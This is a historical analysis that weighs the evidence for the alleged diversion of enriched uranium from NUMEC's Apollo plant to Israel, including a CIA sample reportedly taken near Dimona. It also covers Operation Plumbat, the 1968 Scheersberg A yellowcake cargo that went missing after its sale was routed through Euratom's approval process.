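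Shapiro said he had used the airport meeting to ask the counsellor to hurry a payment. He said that Israel owed NUMEC tens of thousands of dollars for equipment, that the new owner was about to audit the books, and that the money arrived shortly afterwards. The company's ledgers could have confirmed or refuted his account.

### Sloppiness as an explanation

Charles Keller thought sloppy operations explained the loss, and his opinion deserves weight because his oversight of NUMEC's accounts had helped expose the shortage. But he called it a "gut feeling" and said there was no way to tell how or where the uranium had gone. He also had some interest in that explanation, since a theft would have reflected worse on the AEC's oversight than sloppy operations would. Still, he had examined the plant's records at the time, which few of the later accusers had done.

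The NRC staff found instead that the uranium would have been relatively easy to remove. This finding comes from NUREG-0627, a case study of the plant that Altman, Hockert and Quinn completed in January 1980, and Mattson cites it against Keller's point about collusion. The disagreement depends partly on how quickly one assumes the uranium was removed. The unexplained loss had built up over almost eight years at about a kilogram a month, an amount one employee could have carried out each month.

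Shapiro thought repeated small thefts highly unlikely because other workers would have noticed. He added that the uranium carbide made for the rocket programme could catch fire by itself in air, making it especially awkward to steal. Neither point rules out the theft of other material by someone with a good reason to be near it.

Keller's remark that he would choose exactly this kind of plant if he wanted to steal uranium is consistent with his innocent explanation, because poor records make accidental losses larger and harder to trace and also make theft easier to hide. NUMEC's sloppiness is a good reason to doubt that the shortage alone proves a theft, but it does little to reassure someone who already has other reasons to suspect one.

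Shapiro gave Udall a long list of places where uranium might have gone. The plant had more than a hundred exhaust stacks, and three huge fans drew air out of the building. Acid containing uranium soaked into the concrete floor. Maintenance workers sometimes threw away pipes without washing out the deposits, against instructions. A man named Lovett, who had taken part in the AEC's 1965 survey and apparently later worked for NUMEC, found that the plant was losing more uranium in mop water than anyone had expected. These are believable ways to lose uranium, but Shapiro could not say how much the plant had lost through most of them.

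The evidence gave little support to Shapiro's one attempt at a large estimate. In July 1965 he told the AEC about some 800 drums of contaminated tissues and other waste buried on company land. NUMEC had burned some used tissues and found about a gram of uranium in each. To account for the roughly 50 kg then in dispute, the drums would have had to contain 50,000 tissues, or about sixty per drum, which was a plausible number. But the pits yielded less than a fifth of the missing uranium, even counting what had leached into the soil. Shapiro maintained that rain and mud had made the recovery incomplete and that the company had not dug up every pit. He had told the AEC's Howard Brown that the situation was embarrassing, and Brown complained that he had not mentioned the drums during months of almost daily contact.

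The FBI agents who took up the case in 1976 favoured a similar explanation. According to the CIA's record of their meeting that August, they thought working conditions at NUMEC had been so primitive that the estimates of ordinary losses were probably too low. The total loss was fixed, so higher ordinary losses would leave less of it unexplained. A big theft would have required the rest of the plant to be unusually efficient, which nobody believed.

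A CIA participant objected that this relied on accurate records and that NUMEC's had burned. The objection is rather weak, because the AEC and NUMEC's customers had their own figures for what the plant had received and shipped. The agents' theory lacked a measurement of the larger losses it assumed.

It is also uncertain whether NUMEC lost more than comparable plants. Shapiro said that a government report of August 1977 had found no statistical difference. Gilinsky and Mattson maintain that NUMEC's unexplained losses were a significantly larger share of the HEU it handled than at the other plants. Both could be right if losses at the few plants doing such work varied so widely that even a high figure fell within the normal range. But the statistical comparison would then be a weak defence, since it could also have missed a theft.

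### Officials who doubted the story

Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman during the years in question, was Shapiro's most eminent defender. He discussed the case in three books between 1987 and 2001, generally taking Shapiro's side and pointing to other explanations for the missing uranium. According to Thomas's *Reports of missing uranium dogged NUMEC owner Zalman Shapiro for life*, the last of these books, *Adventures in the Atomic Age*, devotes a chapter to Shapiro's innocence. Seaborg had won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and understood how uranium gets lost, but a theft would have disgraced the agency he had headed, and he knew Shapiro well enough to begin a letter "Dear Zal". His opinion is useful on whether the losses could have been accidental, but he had little more evidence than Keller about whether they actually were.

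Oscar Gray, a former NUMEC vice president, told Thomas that the suspicion came from a few CIA and FBI men who knew very little about the subject. He thought a big mystery and a president who supported Israel had excited them. Edward Mason, the engineer on the NRC who had found Duckett's briefing flimsy, called the affair "so James Bondish" and thought Shapiro might have grounds to sue for slander if the CIA's account became public.

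The NRC's general counsel, Peter Strauss, is harder to assign to either side. According to Udall, Strauss left the 1976 briefing thinking that the CIA had a fairly strong belief in a diversion and that, if its information was accurate, the circumstantial case was strong. But Strauss questioned whether the information was reliable, according to documents that Thomas obtained. He noticed that articles about an Israeli bomb were appearing at about the same time and suspected deliberate leaks.

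CIA professionals also disagreed about whether a diversion had occurred, according to a secret General Accounting Office report of December 1978. Shackley had warned his superiors in April 1977 that "contradictory intelligence assessments" might become an issue if the press pursued the case. That August, Senator John Glenn asked what a poll of the CIA officers involved would show, and the CIA's representatives said they could not estimate the result. It is unclear whether the dissenters doubted that Israel possessed enriched uranium or only that the uranium came from Apollo.

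The GAO reported that it "cannot say whether or not there was a diversion", in a passage that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. FBI agents had told the GAO that circumstantial information could lead a person to conclude that there had been one, but that there was no substantive proof. The GAO reached no conclusion partly because the CIA and the FBI had repeatedly refused to give it documents.

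Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, had better access. Officials of the CIA, the FBI and the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), the AEC's main successor, had all briefed him before he wrote to Carter on 2 August 1977. He concluded that a diversion might have occurred but that an intensive search had found no evidence to prove it. In his view, each piece of evidence for one conclusion had a counterpart for the other, so one could only make a personal judgment "based on instinct".

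Gilinsky and Mattson call this contradictory, because Brzezinski first denied there was evidence and then described it as evenly balanced. This seems unfair, since he wrote that no evidence proved a diversion, which is compatible with some evidence on both sides. They also accuse him of understating the missing uranium by a factor of six. They compare his figure with more than 330 kg "by 1968", but NUMEC and its successors reached that total only over the plant's whole life.

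They have a stronger objection to Brzezinski's "intensive search". He accepted ERDA's claim that the AEC had investigated, and he told Carter that the FBI had just finished its investigation, which continued for two more years. The same memorandum dealt with how to keep the CIA's information out of the public debate, so he was not writing only as a neutral judge of evidence. Still, informed people could evidently differ on the evidence, since Brzezinski had heard the CIA's secret case and was not convinced, while Marcum, a member of his staff, had found it persuasive but not conclusive.

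More than thirty years later, Shapiro's supporters tried to have him formally exonerated. On 27 August 2009, Senator Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania asked the NRC to confirm publicly that Shapiro had not been involved in any diversion to Israel. The NRC refused on 2 November, according to the Israel Lobby Archive's *Senator Pressures NRC to Clear NUMEC President of Illegal Uranium Diversions*.

Specter had asked about Shapiro, but the NRC's explanation addressed only the uranium. The NRC said that it could not unequivocally conclude that nobody had diverted nuclear material from the site, and that it could not conclude that the dismantling of the plant had accounted for all the missing material. The first statement does not accuse Shapiro of anything, and the NRC could say the same about almost any plant with large unexplained losses. The second is more informative, because it is a reason not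 to assume that the uranium found in the building settles the question.

### How much "no evidence" is worth

Officials said for years that there was no evidence of a diversion. How much this helps the sceptics depends on how likely an investigation was to find evidence if a theft had occurred. If it would have exposed a real theft half the time, finding nothing should halve the odds that one occurred. If it would have succeeded only one time in ten, finding nothing should cut the odds by a tenth.

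In February 1966 the AEC's staff told the commissioners that they should claim to have no evidence or suspicion of a diversion, while admitting that they could not rule one out. On the same day Seaborg wrote to the chairman of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that an FBI inquiry was unwarranted without evidence or suspicion of a crime. This reasoning was circular, since the AEC lacked evidence partly because nobody had looked for a thief. Its auditors, who were accountants and engineers, had searched records and waste thoroughly for lost uranium, but Mattson finds no sign that the AEC or the FBI looked for evidence of theft when the shortage came to light.

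The FBI did investigate Shapiro in 1968 and 1969, but the CIA's director, Richard Helms, had asked for an inquiry into Shapiro's relations with the Israeli government, not into what happened to the uranium. When AEC officials interviewed Shapiro in August 1969, they apparently never mentioned the missing material, according to the CIA. In April 1976, President Ford's attorney general, Edward Levi, told Ford that because the FBI had not investigated the loss, the Justice Department could not say there was no evidence to support a criminal charge.

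The FBI's associate director then authorised a more serious, "no-holds-barred" investigation. By May 1977 agents had interviewed many people without finding hard evidence of a diversion. This supports the sceptics, because someone involved in a large conspiracy is usually willing to talk.

It does not count for much, though, because the agents started more than ten years late. They told the CIA that they could not get NUMEC's financial records without a subpoena and lacked the evidence to obtain one. The time limit for prosecution had passed, which removed one way of pressing a reluctant witness. They also thought it extremely unlikely that the Justice and State departments would allow a trial.

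The CIA had kept some of its information from the FBI agents as well. IRmep's *CIA releases files about Illegal weapons-grade uranium diversions from US to Israel*, a press release from a research group critical of pro-Israel lobbying, quotes a May 1977 report by Shackley. He wrote that three CIA directors, Helms, William Colby and George H. W. Bush, had decided that giving the FBI "sensitive agent reporting" would endanger sources without helping the investigation. The agents therefore investigated without knowing exactly why the CIA believed that uranium had been stolen.

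### A trace of uranium near Dimona

The case for a diversion reportedly included physical evidence. John Hadden's son told Thomas that in 1965 his father, the CIA's station chief, took the family on a picnic in the Negev within sight of the Dimona reactor and clipped some shrubs with gardening shears. Hadden later said that the plants bore traces of enriched uranium that could only have come from the United States.

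Leaves are sensible to collect because fine dust from machining or chemically processing uranium can escape through ventilation and settle on plants downwind. A laboratory can detect tiny amounts of it. Such dust would be better evidence that someone was working with enriched uranium than that someone was storing it in sealed containers. But it is almost useless for estimating the quantity, because a few grams handled carelessly could leave more dust outside than many kilograms handled well.

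Gilinsky and Mattson date the CIA's sample to 1968. The CIA's list of the documents it sent to Congress includes memoranda of 15 and 23 February 1968 about a possible clandestine shipment of weapons-grade material to Israel. If the sample started the suspicion, it was either collected and analysed in the first six weeks of that year or taken earlier. Hadden may well have sampled more than once. Without a firm date, it is hard to tell whether the uranium arrived before or after the AEC counted the stock at Apollo.

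The reports of what the CIA found have reached the public at several removes:

- Shackley briefed three ERDA officials on 29 July 1977: the acting administrator, Robert Fri, and two generals, Edward Giller and Alfred Starbird. Starbird later told investigators that a CIA official had described a sample from Israel with the signature of the enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. Unnamed government sources passed this on to the Washington Star, which published it in January 1979.
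- On 21 June 1978 two Energy Department inspectors told Seaborg that somebody had picked up enriched uranium in Israel and that it was identifiable as coming from Portsmouth. Seaborg wrote this down the same day.
- Carl Duckett told the reporter Seymour Hersh that CIA operatives had found traces of enriched uranium near Dimona. They resembled the material delivered to Shapiro's plant, Hersh wrote in *The Samson Option*.

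The three accounts are not independent, because all of them seem to go back to one agency and perhaps to one laboratory report. The Energy Department succeeded ERDA, and its inspectors most likely knew of the sample from the same briefing that Starbird attended. Duckett and Shackley both worked for the CIA. The accounts are decent evidence that the CIA believed it had found Portsmouth uranium, but they cannot show that the laboratory was right.

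Giller, who heard the same briefing as Starbird, was more cautious. He stressed that information from human sources might be poor however carefully analysed, and that the United States had lawfully shipped HEU to Israel for its reactor programme. Seaborg's note contains the same innocent explanation, but it is unclear whether he or the inspectors suggested it. The inspectors also told him that "nobody with a scientific background" believed Shapiro had diverted uranium. If so, they either thought the sample was weak evidence or had not heard an enrichment figure that ruled out the lawful shipments.

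The CIA may have had other grounds for its belief. Peter Stockton, who investigated the case for a House subcommittee, told Thomas that the physicist Edward Teller, a CIA consultant, had informed the agency that there was enriched uranium in Israel. Stockton also mentioned a cocktail party at which an American general supposedly overheard an Israeli general talking about material from Apollo. When Glenn asked about the party, Shackley answered that nothing in the CIA's files could be firmly connected with it.

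### How enrichment can identify a source

A laboratory can measure the proportion of each isotope in a uranium sample by separating the atoms by mass. This narrows down the uranium's origin when a particular plant enriches to an unusual level. According to an Energy Department history declassified in 2006, Portsmouth was the only source of uranium enriched to 97.7 percent, and all of it went into fuel for American naval reactors. NUMEC processed such uranium. The only highly enriched uranium that the United States had lawfully sent to Israel was 93 percent enriched, for the research reactor at Nahal Soreq, about 100 kilometres from Dimona.

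When uranium from two sources mixes, its average enrichment lies between theirs, so a genuine reading of 97.7 percent could not have come from Soreq's fuel, whatever had mixed with it. Israel could not have made the material either, if Vanunu was right that production-scale enrichment at Dimona began only in 1979–80.

The method is less reliable in the other direction. Dust near a reactor that ran on natural uranium would probably contain some of that uranium. If a sample were 95 percent naval uranium and 5 percent natural uranium, it would average about 92.9 percent U-235, almost the same as Soreq's fuel. A laboratory might still tell the mixture from Soreq's fuel by examining single particles or the rarer isotopes, but the average alone would not be enough.

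The argument is weakest on the source of the 97.7 percent figure. Seaborg's note and the Star's account of Starbird mention Portsmouth but not that figure. Portsmouth also produced uranium at lower enrichments, so its signature alone does not establish that the sample was naval fuel. Mattson writes in one place that *if* the uranium was 97.7 percent enriched, it must have come from Portsmouth, but elsewhere he gives the figure as the CIA's finding. He and Gilinsky write that the level was high enough to point to Portsmouth. That is a reasonable inference from how others described the sample, but it is not a published measurement.

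Hersh reported that Duckett and other government investigators had acknowledged that there was "no meaningful correlation" between the traces and the uranium processed at NUMEC, which seems to count against the case for a diversion. Mattson rejects this because the special status of 97.7 percent uranium became public only in 2006, fifteen years after Hersh's book. That explains how Hersh could have missed the figure's significance, but Duckett had been a senior CIA official responsible for scientific intelligence and could presumably have learned what the Navy's fuel contained.

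Duckett may have meant that the traces matched uranium from Portsmouth, which supplied several companies, and so could not be tied to NUMEC in particular. In that case, Hersh reported him accurately, and Mattson could still be right about the enrichment. Or Duckett may have been protecting a secret he had already partly revealed.

Shackley's other briefings are also hard to reconcile with a clear result. On 5 August 1977, a week after he spoke to Starbird, he told Congressman Mike McCormack that the CIA had no hard intelligence of a theft from any American nuclear site. Censors removed a few words from the middle of that sentence in the CIA's record, and those words may have qualified it. In February 1978 CIA officials told the NRC that there was no hard evidence that Israel's enriched uranium had come from NUMEC. If the sample was naval uranium, the statement to McCormack would be very misleading,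 but the one to the NRC would still be true because other firms also made naval fuel. The result may have been less definite than Starbird understood, or Shackley may have revealed less to Congress than to ERDA.

As a warning, Gray told Thomas that after China's first nuclear test in 1964, the CIA collected atmospheric traces that seemed to resemble a special blend NUMEC had made for the AEC. Further tests, he said, cleared the company. Gray was hardly neutral, and nobody seems to have published the analysis, but early matches of this kind can be wrong.

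### What the sample would prove

If the CIA's sample really came from the area around Dimona, was not contaminated, and contained uranium enriched to 97.7 percent, then some American naval uranium reached Israel without authorisation. Only Portsmouth made such uranium, the government supplied it only for American naval fuel, and no lawful shipment to Israel contained any. Ordinary losses at Apollo, such as uranium washed down the plant's drains, could not explain how it reached shrubs in the Negev.

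The sample would not prove that the uranium came from NUMEC. Shapiro told Udall that quite a few firms competed for naval fuel work. But NUMEC would be by far the most likely source, because it had the large unexplained losses and the close connections with Israel. The sample also would not show who took the uranium, how much they took or whether Shapiro knew.

It would also have little to do with NUMEC's most famous shortage. The uranium missing from the rocket contract was about 93 percent enriched and could not have produced a reading of 97.7 percent. Since NUMEC mixed scrap from different customers, some of the shortage charged to that contract may have been naval uranium. Otherwise the stolen material would have to be among the losses on other jobs.

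| Enrichment of the sample | What would follow | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| 97.7 percent | Naval uranium reached Israel without authorisation | Which plant it came from, how much, and who took it |
| Well above 93 percent, but below 97.7 | At least some of it was more enriched than Soreq's fuel | The exact source, until other isotopes were checked |
| About 93 percent | Someone had released HEU near Dimona | Whether it was Soreq's fuel, rocket fuel, or diluted naval uranium |
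| Much lower | Some enriched uranium was present | Its original enrichment and almost everything about its source |

If the uranium was enriched to 93 percent, the innocent explanation would be possible but not entirely convincing. Finished reactor fuel is normally sealed in metal cladding and should not shed dust. For it to leave traces near Dimona, somebody would have had to cut it open there or carry contamination over from Soreq. A theft of 93 percent uranium from Apollo could also explain the traces, and the enrichment alone could not show which explanation was right.

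Contamination in the laboratory would weaken even the best result. The CIA has not disclosed which laboratory tested the Israeli sample, and one that also handled naval fuel might have had traces of it on its equipment. Careful analysts would have tested clean samples alongside the Israeli one. If those showed no contamination, the sceptics would have to abandon the claim that no American uranium reached Israel illegally, though they could still defend Shapiro.

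### The records still withheld

The laboratory report would do most to settle the matter. It should give the isotopes, the place and date of collection, the margin of error and the results of any clean samples.

The next most promising record is a letter Helms sent to President Nixon on 8 September 1969. According to the CIA's chronology, it referred to the "NUMEC diversion" and also went to the secretary of defense. IRmep presumes that the censored contents describe the sample. But the phrase "sensitive agent reporting" fits a human informant at least as well, so the letter might reveal a different source. Either way, it would show how sure Helms was when the information was fairly new.

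Uncensored copies of other papers would help to check the hearsay. Censors have removed about a page and a half of Marcum's notes on his telephone call with Shackley of 28 July 1977, the day before the ERDA briefing. They have also removed the entire text of the four-page paper that the CIA let NRC officials read in February 1978, and much of what Fri, Giller and Starbird told the Energy Department's inspector general. If Marcum and Starbird each recorded the same enrichment figure, the figure would be hard to dismiss as a later inference.

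The deletions don't necessarily mean that the CIA's evidence is persuasive, although Gilinsky and Mattson regard them as a "backhanded admission" that it is. An agency might hide a weak report to protect the person who supplied it, or to avoid embarrassment at having believed it.

The CIA has released some of its records on the alleged diversion. In its *final response to requester* (2013), the agency refused to release any of the classified records it had found, though it enclosed four documents that were already public. Two years later, during a lawsuit over the same request, it located seventeen documents, released sixteen with deletions and withheld one completely. The newer releases that Cohen and Burr described in February 2025 deal instead with how Israel deceived American inspectors at Dimona, and there is no sign that the laboratory report has been released since.

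Some useful records may be outside the intelligence files. The Navy and the Energy Department should have accounts of the 97.7 percent uranium sent to each fuel manufacturer and returned. If the other firms' accounts balanced and NUMEC's did not, a confirmed sample would point to Apollo much more directly. If NUMEC's naval accounts also balanced, Mattson would have to explain how the company lost uranium that it had apparently returned.

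## Operation Plumbat and the missing cargo of the Scheersberg A

The loss of uranium in the Plumbat case is certain, whereas nobody has proved that any was stolen from Apollo. In November 1968 the freighter Scheersberg A left Antwerp for Genoa with 560 drums of yellowcake, and fifteen days later it arrived in Turkey without them. Israel denied responsibility, but few officials in Brussels doubted that it had received the cargo. The main dispute is over how many of the people who handled the paperwork believed it.

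Most of the public record comes from two investigations by journalists. TIME's *Uranium* appeared in May 1977, a month after the story broke, and three reporters published a book on the affair in London the next year. Both relied on company papers, shipping records and interviews, some with unnamed sources.

| Date in 1968 | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March | Asmara Chemie, a small West German firm, contracts to buy 200 tons of uranium oxide | Document: the contract |
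| August | SAICA, a paint company in Milan, becomes the declared processor | Document and participant: the amended contract and SAICA's chairman |
| 20 August | Biscayne Traders, a shipping company, registers in Liberia | Document: company records |
| 27 September | Biscayne takes over the ship | Document: company records |
| 30 October | Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency, clears the sale | Journalists' account of Euratom's decision |
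| 17 November | The ship leaves Antwerp with the drums | Shipping records and the dock's loading manager |
| Before 2 December | The crew transfers the drums to an Israeli ship | Participant: one unnamed sailor, at second hand |
| 2 December | The ship reaches Iskenderun, in Turkey, empty | Document: port records |
| Afterwards | The uranium goes to Haifa and then to Dimona | Inference |

### Argentina becomes a harder seller

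By 1968 Israel had reason to look for a new uranium supplier. Argentina's 1963 decree allowed sales contracts for three years and shipments for nine months after that, so it ran out in the autumn of 1966. American diplomats had also been pressing Argentina to attach inspections to its uranium exports. Admiral Oscar Quihillalt, who ran Argentina's atomic energy commission, first answered that safeguards on natural uranium were impractical and that other countries sold without them. By early 1965 he said future sales would carry safeguards like the International Atomic Energy Agency's, according to embassy reports published by the National Security Archive. Argentina's written reply left out this promise, but Israel could no longer count on buying there without conditions.

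Washington was also asking Israel about the uranium it already had. When American scientists raised the subject at Dimona in March 1966, their hosts told them it was a question for "higher officials". Another open purchase would have brought more such questions. TIME instead attributes the secrecy to Israel's fear that the Soviet Union would respond by giving the Arab states nuclear arms. That may have worried Israel too, but the American pressure is much better documented.

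### The order from Wiesbaden

Asmara Chemie made industrial soaps in a couple of cramped rooms in Wiesbaden. In the early 1960s it also began selling creams and foams for cleaning off nerve gas and radioactive fallout, and found customers at American bases and in the West German army. One of its two partners, Herbert Schulzen, had flown for the Luftwaffe in the Second World War. According to the 1978 book, he visited Israel in 1964 as the guest of a furniture manufacturer, and Israeli orders soon followed. After the Six-Day War, his firm supplied the Israeli army with 300 decontamination kits.

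The seller was the Société Générale des Minerais of Brussels, which had a stock of Congolese uranium near Antwerp and was struggling to find buyers. Denis Dewez, the deputy head of its uranium division, had never heard of Asmara and wanted to know whether it could pay. Asmara named a Zurich bank that held the money. Dewez's company had not heard of the bank either, so it made inquiries and was satisfied with the answers.

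These sensible precautions guarded against a buyer without money, but they were useless against one with a government's funds behind it. The AEC had made a similar mistake at Apollo when it relied on the company's duty to pay for lost uranium.

Schulzen said that Asmara was going to mass-produce petrochemicals and needed the uranium as a catalyst. He said the uranium first had to go to Chimagar, a Casablanca firm, for treatment. Chimagar processed seaweed, and one of its executives told TIME that the idea of its receiving uranium was "laughable". Dewez pointed out that because Morocco was outside the European Community, the shipment would need a special permit from the European Commission, which would be slow and difficult to get.

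Schulzen then proposed SAICA, whose chairman, Francesco Sertorio, had been his friend for about twenty years. SAICA was to mix the uranium with another substance and send it back to Asmara in the same drums. It had no equipment for this, and Schulzen suggested borrowing some from a nearby firm. Sertorio said he received $12,000 in advance and wondered about the deal at the time. He later concluded that Asmara had chosen his company "merely to get the uranium out of Antwerp into the Mediterranean".

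Dewez asked to visit Asmara to settle the details. This threatened the plan because he would have seen at once that Asmara's premises were too small to hold 200 tons of material. Schulzen invited him to his house in the hills instead. Several other men attended, and Dewez took them for Asmara's German staff.

### How the plan got round Euratom

Euratom kept track of nuclear material in the six countries that then made up the Community. Firms declared what they held, what they meant to do with it and where they were sending it, and Euratom checked the declarations against each other. This worked reasonably well when at least one of the two firms in a transfer was honest, but it failed when the sender's customer and the declared recipient both kept quiet.

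Replacing Casablanca with Milan turned an export into a transfer between two member states, which needed no special permit. The contract went to Euratom's supply division in Brussels, while the inspectors worked in a separate safeguards division, which was then moving to Luxembourg. Felix Oboussier, a lawyer in the supply division, talked to Dewez in mid-October and asked for a letter from Asmara confirming the details. He also asked Euratom's technical staff whether uranium could serve as a catalyst, and learned that the Dutch government had recently bought some for that purpose. Apparently nobody checked whether Asmara made petrochemicals or whether SAICA could handle uranium.

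The sea route created a second gap. A train could have carried the drums from Belgium through France to Italy, passing customs officers at each border without leaving the Community. The ship took them outside the Community for more than a week with only the crew aboard. Schulzen asked Dewez whether this would count as an export, and Dewez thought it would not.

Euratom then depended on SAICA to report that the drums had arrived. According to TIME, the agency made a routine inquiry two months after the ship sailed and began an investigation when SAICA said it had not received them. The 1978 book describes a slower discovery, in which SAICA left letters unanswered, Euratom blamed the Italian post, and seven months passed before Euratom was sure the drums had not arrived. Euratom's real chance to stop the operation was before it approved the sale. Asking SAICA sooner would have made the investigation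 easier but could hardly have saved the cargo, which was gone within fifteen days.

Euratom's staff may have been less careful because the cargo was only yellowcake. An American expert told TIME that it was "a very low level mineral, not bomb material". That is correct, and an agency with few inspectors would sensibly watch enriched uranium and plutonium first. But Israel needed yellowcake because its Dimona reactor was already running. Jacques Martin, an official in France, which belonged to Euratom, had predicted in 1964 that Israel would turn to Belgium, but there is no sign that his warning reached the people who approved the contract.

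### The ship and its crew

A Swiss lawyer set up Biscayne Traders in one day through Liberia's office in Zurich. Its first president was Burham Yarisal, a Turkish-born trader who already ran other ships. He asked a Hamburg broker for a small freighter and bought the Scheersberg, which he renamed the Scheersberg A. TIME gives the price as $287,000, while the 1978 book gives £160,000, then about $384,000. At least one figure must be wrong or leave out part of the cost.

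Yarisal turned down the sellers' offer to find cargoes for him, and they suspected he wanted the ship to run guns. In October the ship carried an ordinary cargo from Emden to Naples. In Rotterdam in mid-November, the owners told the mostly Spanish crew that they had sold the ship again and dismissed them. The replacement crew was half the normal size. Its captain, who had also commanded the Naples voyage, called himself Peter Barrow and said he came from Cardiff. TIME reports that the crew were Israelis and that the officers carried forged passports, which is why nobody could trace them afterwards.

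The drums were marked "plumbat", which suggests a lead compound and gave the operation its name. Each held about 357 kilograms, so the label would have seemed believable to the men lifting them. The loading manager at Antwerp remembered Schulzen arriving unannounced with a short, fat man in spectacles who counted the drums. If the manager remembered correctly, Schulzen did more than lend his firm's name to the contract.

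### Fifteen days at sea

The only description of the transfer comes from an Israeli sailor who spoke to one of TIME's sources in the Ivory Coast in 1973. He said the ship went straight to the waters between Cyprus and Iskenderun and kept radio silence. There it met an Israeli freighter with a special winch, and the crews moved the drums in total darkness while two gunboats stood by. TIME's sources believed the uranium then went to Haifa.

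The sailor's story is physically plausible, though that does not confirm it. The ship had to average a little over nine knots to cover the roughly 3,400 nautical miles, an ordinary speed for a small freighter but one that left little time for a detour. A late-November night at the transfer site lasts about fourteen hours, so a winch lifting one drum at a time would have had to move one every ninety seconds until dawn. Lifting several in a net would have made the transfer manageable.

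Barrow falsely told the harbour authorities at Iskenderun that he had come from Naples. Most of the dismissed Spaniards rejoined the ship at Palermo a few days later and found that somebody had torn the pages for the voyage out of the log. TIME also mentions scars on the hull, possibly from contact with the other freighter. The scars are weak evidence of this, because TIME describes the ship as it was more than a year later, after it had reportedly refuelled the Israeli missile boats escaping from Cherbourg at Christmas 1969.

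The best evidence of Israel's involvement came from Dan Aerbel, also known as Dan Ert. Norwegian police arrested him in 1973 after an Israeli team murdered a waiter in Lillehammer whom it had mistaken for a Palestinian terrorist. Aerbel told them he worked for the Mossad and, to prove it, said he had owned the Scheersberg A. According to the 1978 book, he added that it had "carried the uranium to Israel". He later denied saying so.

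His denial is hard to accept. Company papers show he was president of Biscayne Traders for more than a year. He also spoke four years before the public heard of any missing uranium, so he could not have got the story from a newspaper. But he took over from Yarisal and, according to the 1978 book, knew few details of the operation. His account is therefore good evidence of who owned the ship, but much weaker evidence of where the drums went. Later writers credit Rafi Eitan, one of the four Israelis who visited NUMEC that September, with organising the operation.

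### The inquiry and the disclosure

When Enrico Jacchia, who ran Euratom's safeguards division, questioned Asmara, Schulzen replied that the company had bought the uranium for a client who had first wanted it sent to SAICA and then "decided differently". When Jacchia asked who the client was, a law firm in Bonn answered that this was a commercial confidence, which Euratom's own charter forbade it to breach. Euratom had no police powers and could not search Asmara's office or force Schulzen to answer, so it turned to the police and security services of the member states.

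Asmara had given SAICA a different explanation. According to Sertorio, the firm telephoned a few days after the ship sailed to say that the vessel had been mysteriously lost and that SAICA could keep the $12,000. Asmara would have raised an alarm if it had really lost a cargo worth $3.7 million, and it would have had no reason to invent a lost ship if its client had merely changed his mind. If Sertorio's account is accurate, he knew within days that the uranium was not coming, long before Euratom did.

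Asmara's other founder, Herbert Scharf, denied knowing anything about the purchase, and a former employee assumed that somebody had misused the firm's name. Scharf may well have been telling the truth, since he had largely handed the business over to Schulzen in 1967. The former employee's explanation is much less convincing, because Schulzen answered Euratom's questions on Asmara's behalf.

Paul Leventhal, a former lawyer for a US Senate committee, made the loss public at a conference in Salzburg in April 1977. The 1978 book traces the leak to a Euratom official who had talked too freely to an American Senate lawyer, a description that fits Leventhal. European Community officials then confirmed that the uranium had disappeared, after nearly nine years of official silence. The evidence that Israel received it comes mostly from Aerbel, the unnamed sailor and journalists.

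### Theft or purchase

The Belgian company agreed to sell the uranium, and no report suggests that it went unpaid, so "theft", as writers sometimes call the affair, is inexact. The seller seems to have received a normal commercial price, since TIME's valuation works out at $18.50 per kilogram and Argentina's minimum price for its sale to Israel had been $15. The Community lost no property either, because its treaty gave it ownership of enriched uranium and plutonium but not of natural uranium. Writers also sometimes call the affair a hijacking, which Euratom's investigators ruled out because the firm that shipped the uranium knew it would never reach Italy.

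The buyers violated the declarations about where the uranium was going and what it was for. The operation was therefore both a purchase under a false end user and a diversion. Whether the seller or any government secretly agreed to this is a separate question.

The trouble the buyers took is the strongest reason to think they deceived everyone in Brussels. They invented a petrochemical business, found a second processor when the first would not do, and received Dewez at a private house to keep him away from Asmara's office. Partners in a covert deal would not have needed to pretend to each other in this way. But much of the story seems to rest on the recollections of people who had reason to appear deceived. Dewez's firm wanted to get rid of a stock it could not sell, and it asked many more questions about Asmara's money than about Asmara's factory. This looks more like a convenient lack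 of curiosity than complicity, since nothing shows that Dewez knew of any connection with Israel.

Sertorio is harder to clear. He took money from an old friend for work his company could not do, and then apparently told no one about the lost ship. That does not mean he knew who the real buyer was.

### Whether Bonn knew

TIME reported that Israel had relied on assurances from the government of West German Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger. According to its unnamed sources, Bonn agreed to let Israel disguise the purchase as a private West German transaction. In return, Israel promised access to an advanced uranium separation process that could be used to make nuclear weapons. Officials in Bonn would neither confirm nor deny this in 1977.

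Several facts make the claim more plausible. Schulzen refused to discuss the affair with TIME because "secret service agencies" were involved, and he complained that governments had kept the disappearance secret. He might have meant only the Israeli service, but his reference to governments suggests he thought officials knew more than they admitted. There was also a precedent in 1960, when Argentina authorised the sale of six tons of yellowcake to two West German companies, Nukem and Metallgesellschaft. Roberto Ornstein, an official of the Argentine atomic commission, later told the researcher Gaby Weber that this uranium went to Israel. The National Security Archive, which reports the interview, treats it as a reason to look into the nuclear connection between the two countries. Ornstein's account does not show that the West German government approved the transfer.

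The reported bargain is the least convincing part of the story. According to Vanunu, large-scale enrichment at Dimona was still a decade away in 1968, so Israel is unlikely to have had an advanced process to offer. West Germany was also developing its own centrifuges, and in 1970 it agreed to enrich uranium jointly with Britain and the Netherlands. Israel may have promised research results that looked more valuable then than they do now, or TIME's sources may have confused enrichment with the separation of plutonium.

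The Moroccan mistake is also slight evidence against official help. Anyone in Bonn who knew the Community's rules could have warned the planners that sending uranium to Casablanca would require a special permit. Schulzen seems to have learned this from Dewez. If Bonn did give assurances, it probably promised to ignore the operation and took no part in planning it.

TIME says that a West German investigation stopped "abruptly" and "mysteriously" soon after it began in 1969. A government that had approved the purchase would have wanted the investigation stopped. But a government that knew nothing beforehand could also have stopped it once it suspected Israel, to avoid a quarrel with a friendly state. Or prosecutors might have decided that they had no case against Asmara. The halt is therefore weaker evidence that anybody knew in advance than that somebody did not want to find out more.

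The 1978 book gives a different account, in which only the West German police made a serious effort. They boarded the Scheersberg A when it next entered German waters, about a year after the uranium voyage, and found the pages missing from the log. This was presumably at Brake, where the ship arrived on 30 December 1969. Both accounts can be right if somebody halted the main inquiry but the police left an alert for the ship in force. Willy Brandt had also replaced Kiesinger as chancellor in October 1969, but the change of government is only a partial explanation because Brandt had been Kiesinger's foreign minister.

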